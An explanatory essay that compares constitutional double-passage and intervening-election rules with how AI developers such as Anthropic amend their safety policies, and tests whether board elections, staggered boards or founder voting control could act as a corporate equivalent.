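# Corporate substitutes for an intervening election when an AI developer loosens its safety policy

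## Intervening elections and how AI developers change safety policies

An intervening election is a general election that must fall between two approvals of a measure, or between its approval and the day it takes effect. Several constitutions, including Sweden's, require one. Sweden's parliament must approve the same text of a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the votes, so voters can replace its members before the second vote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, can amend its rules for limiting catastrophic risk with one vote of its board of directors. The board can vote on any day, and the new rules can take effect immediately.

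In a safety policy, also known as a frontier safety framework, an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Developers write these policies themselves and revise them as they learn more. Some revisions are loosenings, meaning they permit something the policy used to forbid or drop something it used to require. People outside the company who relied on the earlier policy can't vote on these changes.

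### Two approvals with an election between them

The Swedish constitution consists of four fundamental laws. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the English text of the law on Sweden's system of government, lists the other three, which cover the succession to the throne, freedom of the press, and free expression in other media. No other law may conflict with these four. To amend any of them, the Riksdag (the national parliament) must take two identically worded decisions with a Riksdag election between them, according to its *Constitutional amendments pending decision*. This is a form of double passage, a rule that requires two approvals at separate times.

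The procedure starts when the sitting Riksdag debates an amendment and votes for it. The amendment then remains pending while voters elect a new Riksdag, as they ordinarily do every four years. Once the new members have met, they can vote on the pending text. If they do not approve it in this confirming vote, the amendment lapses. Any change to the text makes it a new proposal, which needs its own first vote and election.

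The identical-wording requirement stops a majority from showing voters one text and enacting another. At least nine months must normally pass between the chamber first receiving the proposal and election day, which prevents a government from pushing an amendment through its first vote in the last weeks of a campaign. Since 1980 the Riksdag has also been able to put a pending amendment to a binding referendum. The Riksdag says the whole procedure is meant to give time for reflection.

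Swedish politicians use this procedure routinely. Before the general election of September 2026, the Riksdag had approved a group of amendments once, and they could take effect only if the next Riksdag approved them in the same words. Sweden lets parliament skip the election for a lesser law, the Riksdag Act, which regulates parliament's own work and ranks between the constitution and ordinary law. Members can amend its main provisions either by the same two-decision procedure or in a single decision with a majority of at least three quarters.

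### One approval and a delayed start

The United States has a different version that applies only to the pay of members of Congress. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, no law "varying the compensation for the services of the Senators and Representatives" takes effect "until an election of Representatives shall have intervened". Congress proposed the amendment in 1789, and the states did not finish ratifying it until 1992.

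Here Congress votes once to pass a law on its own pay, and the president signs it as usual. The law is then valid, but the new salary takes effect only after the next election for the House of Representatives, all of whose seats come up every two years. No further vote is needed, so if the new Congress dislikes the raise, it has to repeal the law.

The two forms differ in what happens when nobody acts. A Swedish amendment fails unless its supporters win again, while an American pay law takes effect unless its opponents assemble a majority to undo it. A company that adopts the device must choose between these defaults, and the choice matters because a busy board is more likely to leave a matter alone than to reopen it.

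The American form is also weaker in some ways. It sets no minimum interval, so a pay law passed in October of an election year waits for weeks, while one passed just after the election waits for about two years. The amendment refers only to an election of Representatives, and senators serve six-year terms, so a senator can vote for a raise and collect it before facing the voters. A law can also adjust pay by formula. In *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld automatic yearly adjustments to congressional pay under a 1989 statute. An election had passed since Congress enacted the formula, and the court did not treat each year's adjustment as a new law that needed another election.

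### Who decides inside a company

A company's shareholders are loosely comparable to a state's citizens. A shareholder (usually called a "stockholder" in American law) owns one or more shares of the company, each of which normally carries a claim on its profits and a vote at its meetings. Someone with a million shares therefore usually has a million votes. Shareholders elect directors, who together form the board, rather than running the business themselves. The board appoints the chief executive officer (CEO), supervises the managers and makes the largest decisions itself. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, directors normally decide by majority vote at a meeting, or without a meeting if all of them consent in writing. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but they do not ordinarily vote on internal policies, including safety policies.

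A company can issue several classes of shares, each with different rights. Anthropic has five. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, and the statement describes the five classes as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share |
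| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |

Classes E, F and T carry no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The "general matters" in the table include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's directors therefore have two sets of selectors, meaning people who choose, renew or remove them: the trustees, who select the majority, and the stockholders, who select the rest. Among stockholders, the founders can outvote everyone else combined. That makes Anthropic a controlled company, the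 stock exchange's term for a listed company in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a business that declares a purpose beyond profit. Its directors balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the declared purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the legal form allows a board to do this, while Anthropic told investors that the company is required to do it. Either way, the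 form affects what directors may or must consider when they vote on loosening a safety policy. It does not require a second vote, and balancing three interests leaves directors a lot of discretion.

### What a safety policy contains

Anthropic first published its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Version 3.4, from July 2026, gives a fair idea of what such documents contain. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the policy as a voluntary framework and a living document.

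Much of Anthropic's safety policy consists of capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger protections. One threshold covers systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers systems that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The policy lists protections for each threshold. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its classifier guards (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), its controls on which trusted users may bypass those guards, and its security measures. Since version 3.0, a separate column has listed recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

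Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the protections in place and the reasons for going ahead despite the remaining risk. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy also provides for outside review, employee reports of breaches, and a yearly third-party check on whether the company followed its own procedures.

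A loosening can affect any of this, and many are small. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were to receive unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 employees receive them unredacted, while the rest get a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic explained that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter handling as the company grows. Before May 2025, the company's security standard had to protect against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, on the grounds that the threats the standard was meant to counter did not warrant protection against either group. That may well be right, but the change was still a loosening, and the company that wanted it also classified it as minor.

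### How Anthropic amends its policy

Item 8, the last governance commitment in Section 4 of the RSP, covers changes to the policy. The CEO and the RSO propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with the LTBT". Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences from the previous version in a change log.

The clause lacks nearly everything that makes an amendment slow under the Swedish procedure. It requires no second vote and no interval between proposal and approval, or between approval and effect. The developer only has to publish the change on its effective date, so employees, customers and governments may first read about a loosening on the day it starts to apply. The clause also doesn't require the deciders, the people whose votes or signatures approve a change, to be reappointed or replaced first. The directors who adopted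 a commitment one month can drop it the next, and the CEO, one of the two people who can propose the change, also sits on the board that approves it.

Item 8 requires the board only to consult the LTBT. The LTBT chooses most of the directors, which presumably gives its opinion some weight, but the board can still vote against its advice. Other parts of the policy give the LTBT more power. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The LTBT must also approve the choice of external reviewers. Anthropic was evidently willing to give the LTBT a veto over particular decisions, but did not give it one over changes to the policy. Item 8 sets no stricter procedure for changing any part of the policy, so the board could remove the LTBT's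 approval rights by the same single vote, after consulting it. By contrast, Sweden's amendment rule is part of the Instrument of Government, so the Riksdag would have to follow that rule, including the second vote, to abolish it.

Version 3.4 was still the current text in mid-November 2026, and item 8 does not appear in any of the change summaries Anthropic published for versions 3.1 to 3.4. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the next four versions followed on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July, at gaps of 27 to 43 days. No country holds general elections that often, and a yearly shareholder meeting could have fallen in only one of the four gaps.

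Not all of these frequent revisions loosened the policy. Version 3.2 strengthened the trust by letting it request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 loosened the rule on internal sharing but also required Anthropic to disclose where it had redacted a public report. Sweden doesn't have to decide which amendments loosen the rules and which tighten them, because its requirement covers all amendments. A company that put every threshold correction through two votes would take on a heavy burden and delay improvements along with other changes. If it required the second vote only for loosenings, someone would have to decide which changes are loosenings, and the example of version 2.2 suggests that the people proposing the changes should not make that decision.

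Anthropic's practice can also loosen without any amendment to the RSP, and a second vote attached to item 8 would not cover such changes. This difficulty is similar to the one about pay formulas in the United States. Anthropic's safety goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company may revise, though it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. Anthropic commits either to maintain the protections described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report. The RSO makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

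Other developers are no stricter about amendment. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations on proposed changes, and the company's leadership decided. Google DeepMind, in its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta, in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, said they expected to revise their frameworks as understanding of the risks improved. None of the three companies required a change to wait for a second vote or for new decision-makers.

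An AI developer could easily require a second vote before loosening its safety policy, but it is harder to see what should have to happen between the two votes, since no company holds a general election. Shareholders may elect new directors at their meetings, and shareholders, users or employees could vote on the change itself. Trustees' terms end, and safety committees change members. An outside reviewer could examine the proposal afresh, and a new generation of models usually arrives within months. The question is whether any of these events could do for a safety policy what an election does between two votes of the Riksdag.

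## What the election does, and how to test a substitute

An election between two parliamentary votes has several effects. For example, it can change who sits in parliament, and it puts months between the votes, which gives people time to calm down and learn more. A corporate event might reproduce only one of these effects, so it helps to separate them before looking for a substitute.

### A rule that came before its reasons

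The Belgians who invented the intervening election did not record its purpose. Under Article 195 of the Belgian constitution, parliament first declares which provisions need revision. That declaration dissolves both houses, voters elect new ones, and the new houses decide on the amendments. In its *Opinion on the Revision of the Constitution of Belgium* (2012), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, traced most of this procedure to the Dutch constitution of 1815. The Belgians themselves added the need for consent in two successive parliamentary terms in 1831. They held virtually no debate on the dissolution and left no commentary on it, and the Commission concluded that its justification was "rationalised only afterwards".

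Later writers gave several overlapping reasons for the intervening election. Proposals have time to mature, so parliament does not amend in haste. Candidates take positions on the amendment during the campaign, so voters in effect vote on it indirectly. The new members consider the question afresh, and the election gives them a special mandate to revise the constitution. The Venice Commission found that Belgian practice only partly serves these purposes. Planned amendments normally play little or no role in the campaign, and the Commission called the hoped-for public debate a "legal fiction". Many politicians saw the declaration as a way to pick an election date that suited them.

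A rule can have a good justification that played no part in its adoption. Jon Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish translation of an essay on constitutions, separates what a rule does from why people adopted it. For example, he thinks nobody adopted the rule that two successive legislatures must pass an amendment in order to stop people's preferences from reversing over time, but it may have that effect. Elster had earlier described some democratic institutions as forms of precommitment, in which a society binds itself in advance, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before passing the Sirens. He came to think he had taken the comparison too seriously, partly because the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls this view extreme but probably nearer the truth than its opposite.

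Seip's remark applies to companies too. A board that adopts a confirming vote may want to restrain its own future impulses, or to limit what colleagues and successors it doesn't trust can do. Whatever the board's motive, the rule's effect depends on what happens between the two votes. Belgium's experience shows that a procedure can seem sound as written and still only partly achieve its purpose.

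### The separate jobs

Most obviously, an intervening election lets voters replace the members who decide on an amendment. Members who voted for it may lose their seats, and their successors have no past vote to defend. Voters can also return the same majority, which then confirms the amendment. Either way, someone other than the members decides who returns, and new members would mean much less if the outgoing majority picked them.

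An election also lets the selectors judge the proposal. Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, describes this as an indirect way of involving the people, but warns that the amendment may overshadow everything else in the campaign or get lost among the other issues. Bulmer (2017), in *Dissolution of Parliament*, similarly calls an early election a crude substitute for a referendum, because many issues are at stake in any general election. A voter who dislikes an amendment may still back the party behind it because of the party's tax policy. The selectors can judge the proposal only if they know of it before they choose, whereas members can lose their seats even if no voter has heard of it.

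Time between the votes lets passions cool. Elster uses "passion" broadly, for anger, greed and fear but also for drunkenness and craving. A passion can distort someone's view of the consequences, drive them out of mind, or win even when the person sees them clearly. Waiting helps in each case, provided the passion fades. It does much less about a lasting interest, and Elster argues that constitution-writers used supermajorities (voting thresholds above one half) for that problem. Most members of the French assembly of 1789–91 saw the king's veto, which could only suspend a law, as a way to cool an excited majority. The Americans let Congress override a presidential veto only by a supermajority, because they feared unwise laws that served standing interests, such as schemes for issuing paper money. In Bulgaria, a longer delay can make up for a smaller majority in parliament. An amendment can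 pass with three quarters of all members in three votes on different days, or, if it gets more than two thirds but less than three quarters, it can come back after two to five months and pass with two thirds.

This cooling-off does not require an election. According to Böckenförde, Estonia, Italy and Jamaica make parliament pass an amendment twice, with a fixed interval between the votes, and such intervals are usually about three months.

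A delay can also correct a bias that involves no strong feeling, the tendency to overvalue whatever comes soonest. Elster draws on psychologists who hold that people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a benefit *t* periods away is worth only 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value today, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per month, and a developer values an early release at 6 and a safer release one month later at 10. If it chooses on the day of the early release, that release is worth 6 and the safer one is worth 10/2, or 5, so it releases early. If it has to choose three months ahead, the early release is worth 6/4, or 1.5, and the safer one 10/5, or 2, so it waits. A developer that discounted the future by a constant percentage each month would never switch. However, the evidence for such reversals comes from individuals and animals, and Elster warns against treating a group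 as one large person.

New information can also arrive in the meantime. Ekeli's *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?* starts from the theory of deliberative democracy, whose supporters hope that argument and new facts will change people's preferences before they vote. He would have two successive parliaments approve an amendment by simple majority, at least a year apart, and then put it to a referendum. The value of waiting for information depends on the circumstances. Fagan and Khan, who study the timing of legal rules, describe a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which lawmakers have more reason to delay a rule when the legal environment is becoming more certain and when the rule's immediate benefits are small. For a safety policy, these conditions will often conflict. A developer may learn a lot about its models in three months of testing, but it probably wants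 to loosen the policy because the immediate benefit is large.

An intervening election also makes today's deciders unsure who will hold power later. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, uses the term "veil rule" for a rule that curbs self-interest by leaving deciders uncertain who will gain from a decision. He interprets the American rule that delays changes in congressional pay until after an election as a veil rule. A member with an unsafe seat can't tell whether the higher salary will go to him or to the rival who beats him. Without the delay, a member who expected to lose would be especially tempted to raise his own pay before leaving office. The rule is more commonly explained as a way to make legislators answer to the voters for a pay rise, but Vermeule points out that voters could punish them even without the delay, because the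 constitution already obliges Congress to publish its proceedings and its spending.

This veil would be thin in a company. Members of Congress lose their salary when they lose their seat, but the gains from a looser safety policy go mainly to the company and its owners, and a director who loses a board seat can keep any shares he owns. A founder with lasting voting control faces little uncertainty. The veil might still affect how much discretion a board is willing to grant, because directors who trust the current managers with a broad exemption may hesitate to leave it to whoever runs the company in two years. For this to work, the delay has to extend into a period the directors can't foresee. Elster considers a ten-year gap between adopting a constitution and putting it into effect, but rejects it as utopian and probably undesirable, because people tend to rewrite constitutions in crises,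 when they need the new one quickly.

Finally, an intervening election makes change harder. Supporters have to keep a coalition together, spend time on the matter twice and risk losing the second vote. In Iceland and the Netherlands, parliament is dissolved when it approves an amendment, and Böckenförde reports that politicians there usually wait until the term is nearly over to propose one. The rule therefore leads to fewer amendments rather than more elections. A developer with a similar rule would presumably save its loosenings for the same time each year.

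Veil rules hinder good changes as well as bad ones. Vermeule argues that they reduce an institution's "energy", because people do less when they can't see what they stand to gain, and he thinks a ten-year delay on all legislation could be disastrous in a fast-changing society. Ekeli adds that very rigid procedures can lead courts and politicians to change a constitution informally. A board facing a slow amendment rule could do the same by interpreting the existing safety policy loosely, which outsiders would find harder to see than a published amendment.

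Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that rules about timing can reduce agency problems, in which people who act for others pursue their own ends, and can "mitigate deliberative pathologies", meaning faults in how a group reasons. Of the election's jobs, replacing the deciders, letting selectors judge and drawing a veil address agency problems, while cooling and new information address bad reasoning. Three more months of reflection will probably not change the minds of directors who want a loosening because they profit from it, but may be enough to correct a vote made in a panic over a rival's release, without replacing any directors.

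### The argument for a corporate version

The case for giving a company something like an intervening election rests on four premises:

1. The first vote may reflect a passing pressure, such as a competitor's launch or a large customer's deadline.
2. The people who decide later may be free of that pressure.
3. Those who select the later deciders know of the proposal when they make their choice.
4. Those selectors do not share the interest that moved the first deciders.

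All four can be disputed, but if they hold, a second approval is some evidence that the loosening has lasting merit, and a refusal may prevent a mistake.

The commercial pressure on an AI developer may not pass, because one rival launch follows another and the developer needs revenue every month to pay for computing power. That makes the pressure look more like the standing interests for which Elster recommends supermajorities than like the passions for which he recommends delay. Some votes do take place under unusual strain, for instance when a finished model fails a threshold a week before its announced release. It is plausible that the pressure will pass in those cases, but much less so when management has wanted the change for a year.

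Later deciders may also face the same pressure. A new director joins the same company, reads the same forecasts and relies on the same managers to explain the risks. Vermeule describes a trade-off between information and neutrality: a specialist who has worked in an industry understands it but has friends in it, while a generalist lacks both the ties and the knowledge. A director from outside the AI industry might be free of the pressure but know too little to question what the staff say about a model. The premise holds best if newcomers have their own source of technical advice.

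Whether the selectors know of the proposal depends on when the developer publishes it. Anthropic's present rule lets publication wait until the day the change takes effect, so the people choosing directors might never hear of a pending loosening. A corporate version would have to require publication straight after the first approval. Belgian experience suggests that even then the selectors may focus on other matters, and stockholders who follow the share price may give a safety policy no more attention than Belgian voters give Article 195. A company does have one advantage over a state, because a small body of trustees can read a ten-page amendment and question the people who wrote it before filling a seat, which an electorate of millions can't do.

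The last premise is probably the weakest for most companies. Voters in a democracy live under the constitution that their representatives amend, but the people who would suffer from a catastrophic misuse of an AI model mostly have no vote in the company that built it. Those who do have votes tend to gain from faster releases. In a controlled company, the person who elects the directors may also be the one whose managers proposed the change. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to address this problem, but its trustees' lack of a financial stake does not guarantee independent judgement. Trustees may well pick directors who share their view of the company's mission, and those directors will then tend to vote the same way.

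The argument can survive the loss of some premises. If the pressure is permanent but the second set of deciders has no interest in the outcome, their approval would still be worth having, but there would be no reason to delay their vote. The device would then work like what Vermeule calls a recusal rule, which hands a decision to someone who can't gain from it. When the US Senate tries a president on impeachment charges, for example, the Chief Justice presides in place of the vice president, who would become president after a conviction. If instead the selectors share the first deciders' interest but the pressure is temporary, waiting could be enough, even if the same people vote again. If the pressure is permanent and the selectors share the interest, a second vote would probably only delay the loosening.

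### Five test questions

Five questions can show which of these situations a proposed substitute would create.

1. **Who votes the second time?** If the same people vote, the substitute can work only by changing their minds.
2. **Who chose them?** New deciders bring an independent judgement only if their selectors do not stand to gain from the loosening in the same way as its proposers.
3. **Were they chosen after the proposal was public?** If their selection came earlier, the selectors had no chance to take the proposal into account.
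4. **Can the proposers appoint or remove them?** Someone who owes a seat to the chief executive, or could lose it at the chief executive's wish, has a reason to confirm.
5. **What happens if nobody confirms?** The loosening can lapse, as a Swedish amendment does, or take effect anyway, as an American pay law does.

The Riksdag does well on these questions. For comparison, the right-hand column shows a bare waiting period, in which a hypothetical developer has its existing board vote again after 90 days.

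| Question | Swedish amendment | Same board, 90 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who votes the second time? | The newly elected Riksdag | The directors who approved the change |
| Who chose them? | Swedish voters | The company's usual selectors |
| Chosen after the proposal was public? | Yes | No |
| Can the proposers appoint or remove them? | No, though parties choose their own candidates | Possibly, and a chief executive on the board also votes |
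| What if nobody confirms? | The amendment lapses | The developer can choose either default |

The 90-day wait has some value because directors could cool off or read a new test result, and if the proposal lapsed by default, its opponents on the board would get another chance. But the same directors still make the decision, so the wait's value depends on what they learn in those 90 days. A version of the fourth question applies here too. Can the proposers appoint or remove the people who supply the new information? A report from the chief executive's own staff gives the board less reason to reconsider than one from someone whose job does not depend on the release.

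Even with good answers to all five questions, a confirming vote would be of little use if the board could abolish it in a single vote. Elster gives the example of Poland in the early 1990s, where parliament needed a two-thirds majority to override the constitutional court. An ordinary law set that threshold, so a simple majority could change it, and Elster considered it essentially fictitious. A rule requiring a confirming vote therefore has to apply to its own repeal, as Sweden's does. Whether a court would enforce the rule is a separate question.

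### How much turnover is enough?

Simple arithmetic shows how weak a safeguard replacing a few deciders may be. Suppose a board of seven approves a loosening by 5 votes to 2, and the confirming vote needs four votes in favour. Between the two votes, some randomly chosen members leave and newcomers replace them. Members who stay vote as they did before, and each newcomer independently opposes the change with probability one half. These assumptions are for illustration and do not describe any real board.

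The change fails only if its support falls from five votes to three or fewer. One newcomer can't cause that, because even if the newcomer replaces a supporter and votes no, the four remaining supporters are enough to pass it.

With two newcomers, the change fails only if both departing members were supporters and both newcomers oppose it. Of the 21 possible pairs of departing members, 10 consist of two supporters. The probability that both newcomers oppose the change is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability of defeat is therefore 10/21 × 1/4 = 10/84, or about 12%.

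With four newcomers there are 35 possible groups of departing members, and more than one combination can defeat the change.

| Supporters among the four who leave | Number of such groups | Supporters who stay | Most newcomers who can vote yes if the change is to fail | Probability of no more than that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11/16 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 5/16 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1/16 |

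Weighting each probability by the number of groups gives a probability of defeat of (5 × 11 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 1) / (35 × 16) = 165/560, or about 29%. So the loosening still passes about seven times in ten when a majority of the board changes. If all seven members leave, the probability of defeat rises only to 50%, because the result then depends on seven coin flips.

The newcomers' views matter more than their number. With four newcomers, the probability that the change is defeated rises from 29% to about 72% if each opposes it with probability 80%, and falls to about 4% if each opposes it with probability 20%.

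Other safeguards can be as effective as replacing many directors. If the confirming vote needed five votes instead of four, a single newcomer could defeat the change by replacing a supporter and voting no, which happens with probability 5/7 × 1/2 = 5/14, or about 36%. That is higher than the probability of defeat with four newcomers and a four-vote threshold. Directors who stay may also change their minds. Suppose the threshold is four, nobody leaves, the two opponents still vote no, and each of the five supporters independently has a one-in-five chance of switching to no. The change fails if at least two switch, which happens with probability 1 − (4/5)⁵ − 5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴, or about 26%. A cooling-off period and new information could therefore do nearly as much as four random replacements, but only if the directors are open to persuasion.

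All the figures for newcomers assume that the selectors are indifferent to the loosening. If they appoint only people who support it, replacing a director can add a vote in favour but never remove one. Support never drops below five, so the probability of defeat is zero, even with seven new directors.

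## A new board after a shareholder meeting

The annual shareholder meeting is the closest thing a company has to a general election. A developer could copy the Swedish procedure almost exactly. The board would approve and publish a loosening of the safety policy in February, shareholders would elect directors in June, and the board would vote again in July. The loosening would lapse unless the board approved the same text in the second vote.

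In theory, a new board does well on the test questions. By default, all the directors of an American company stand for election every year, so every director who votes on the proposal in July would have been elected after it became public. But an election can replace directors only if other candidates can win, and at most companies there are no other candidates.

### How directors get elected

At a large listed company, a committee of sitting directors usually picks the candidates, and the board nominates one for each seat. The company sends shareholders a form for voting without attending and a proxy statement, which describes the matters up for a vote. The *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed ten nominees for its June meeting, including the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Shareholders can oppose a nominee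 on such a list, but they can't choose somebody else. The remaining directors can usually also fill vacancies between meetings, which is called co-optation. A director appointed this way reaches the next meeting already in office and with the board's support.

An investor who wants to offer an alternative has to nominate rival candidates and campaign for them in what is called a proxy contest. The investor pays for the campaign but gets only part of the benefit. If a contest costs $5 million and the investor owns 1% of the company, winning has to raise the company's value by $500 million for the investor to break even. Preventing a dangerous release might be worth far more than that to the world, but most of that value would not be reflected in the share price.

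Contests are therefore rare. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) counts 36 in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies. Only two were at companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large ones. In 32 of the 36, the challengers wanted some of the seats rather than control of the board.

Company bylaws commonly require challengers to name their candidates at least three months before the anniversary of the previous meeting. If a board approved a loosening in May for a June meeting, shareholders would know about it when they voted, but it would be too late to nominate opposing candidates. A rule that relied on the meeting would have to require the first approval to come before the nomination deadline. Otherwise, a board could avoid challengers by approving its loosenings between the deadline and the meeting.

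If an unopposed nominee gets more votes against than for, the outcome depends on the company's voting standard. Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote. Under majority voting, a nominee needs more votes for than against, but in Delaware a sitting director who falls short normally stays until a successor takes over or the director resigns. Many companies therefore expect that director to offer to resign, but the rest of the board can refuse the resignation.

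Directors who fail to win majority support often stay on the board. Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, found 63 American nominees who fell short of a majority in the 2026 season. By the August count, only four had left their boards, and boards had rejected the resignations of 11. Kumar and McGowan (2026), in *Director Elections*, found 25 nominees below 50% in the season up to mid-May, of whom 15 were elected anyway because their companies did not use a majority standard. Shareholders seem fairly unconcerned about this. Several companies held votes in 2026 on shareholder proposals to make failed directors leave within nine months, and Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, put average support at 14.8%.

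Nominees fail even less often at the largest companies. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that S&P 500 nominees received 96.3% of the vote on average, and that six of several thousand fell below 50%. Very few nominees fell below 50% in the whole Russell 3000 either. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore count 50, while Castro and colleagues count 28.

### Turnover on boards and in parliaments

Directors do leave, mostly by retiring. In the 488 companies covered by Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026), 364 of the 5,204 directors, or 7%, were new independent directors (from outside management). Half the boards had no new independent director that year, 32% had one and 18% had more than one. The average board has between ten and eleven members.

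At the British general election of July 2024, by comparison, 335 of the 650 people elected to the House of Commons (52%) had never sat there before. Voters had voted out a government after fourteen years, and a quieter election would replace far fewer members. Parliaments also go years between elections, while the figure for boards covers one year. If 7% of directors were new each year and every director was equally likely to leave, about a quarter of a board would be replaced in four years (1 − 0.93⁴ = 25%), and half in between nine and ten years.

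The board that holds a confirming vote after one annual meeting would therefore usually have nearly the same members as before. 82% of S&P 500 boards gained one new independent director or none. In the earlier example, where a seven-member board approved a loosening by five votes to two, a single new director could not defeat it.

The few new directors are also chosen differently from MPs. British voters who wanted a different MP could vote for one, but shareholders usually vote on a candidate picked by the board's own nominating committee. The effective choice therefore lies with the directors whose decision the newcomer is supposed to check. A board that had just approved a loosening probably wouldn't look for someone likely to oppose it. Still, boards don't necessarily screen candidates for their views on AI safety, and a new director with relevant expertise might well see a problem the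 others had missed, which would give the board new information more than a new mandate from shareholders.

### Staggered boards

Some companies have a staggered (or classified) board, which divides the directors into groups, usually three. Shareholders elect one group at each annual meeting for a three-year term, so on a board of twelve, four seats come up for election each year.

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examines how staggered boards affect hostile takeovers, in which a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. A board can block such a bid with a "poison pill", a device that would make the bidder's stake far less valuable once it passed a certain size. A determined bidder therefore tries to replace a majority of the directors with people who will withdraw the pill. If every seat comes up at once, the bidder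 can do this at a single meeting. If the board is staggered, the bidder can win at most a third of the seats at the first meeting and has to win again a year later to gain a majority.

Bebchuk and colleagues studied all hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. No bidder gained control of a board through elections when the target had an "effective" staggered board, meaning one whose rules gave the bidder no way to take control without winning two elections. With such a board, an average target's chance of staying independent rose from 34% to 61%. These bidders had a great deal of money and could offer shareholders a specific price. People campaigning over a safety policy would have neither advantage, so they would probably find it even harder to win two elections.

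Blocking a loosening can take fewer seats than controlling a company, though. Suppose all twelve directors approve a loosening and the confirming vote needs seven. If opponents win all four seats at the first meeting, eight supporters remain and the loosening still passes by 8 votes to 4. Opponents would have to win four more seats at the second meeting to block it. But if the first vote was 8 to 4 and the four seats that came up all belonged to supporters, winning those seats would leave only four supporters, so one meeting would be enough. Staggered terms therefore protect a loosening much better when the board is united than when it is divided.

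A staggered board can prevent shareholders from voting on particular directors in a given year. In 2026 the investor John Chevedden, who files more shareholder proposals than anyone else in America, asked shareholders to vote against 20 directors whose companies had excluded his proposals. Westcott found that six of the 20 were not up for election that year because their boards were staggered.

A developer with a staggered board could require two meetings between the votes instead of one. This would give shareholders a chance to replace a majority of the board, but it would delay any loosening by one to two years. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so a delay that long would change its whole revision process, even for corrections that nobody opposes.

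Staggered boards have become less common at large companies. Bebchuk and colleagues found them at 58% of a large sample of major public companies in 1998. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) notes that many of the larger companies that investors once pressed hardest have since dropped them. All eight shareholder proposals against staggered boards voted on in the first half of 2026 passed, with 82% support on average according to Marchis-Mouren and Lapore. Newly listed companies still often adopt staggered boards, and several AI developers are newly listed or may soon be.

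### When the founders hold the votes

At most large AI developers, who holds the votes matters more than how the board is structured. A company can give its founders shares with extra votes, which lets them sell most of the business and still control board elections.

Alphabet has done this with ten-vote shares. Its Class B shares, of which there are about 836 million, carry ten votes each. They hold 8.36 billion of the company's 14.18 billion votes, or 59%, although they are only about 7% of all shares. The founders, Page and Brin, own most of Class B and together control nearly 53% of the votes. They also had a majority at the time of an earlier shareholder proposal for equal votes, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which put their share at 52%. Together they could elect a director even if every other shareholder were opposed.

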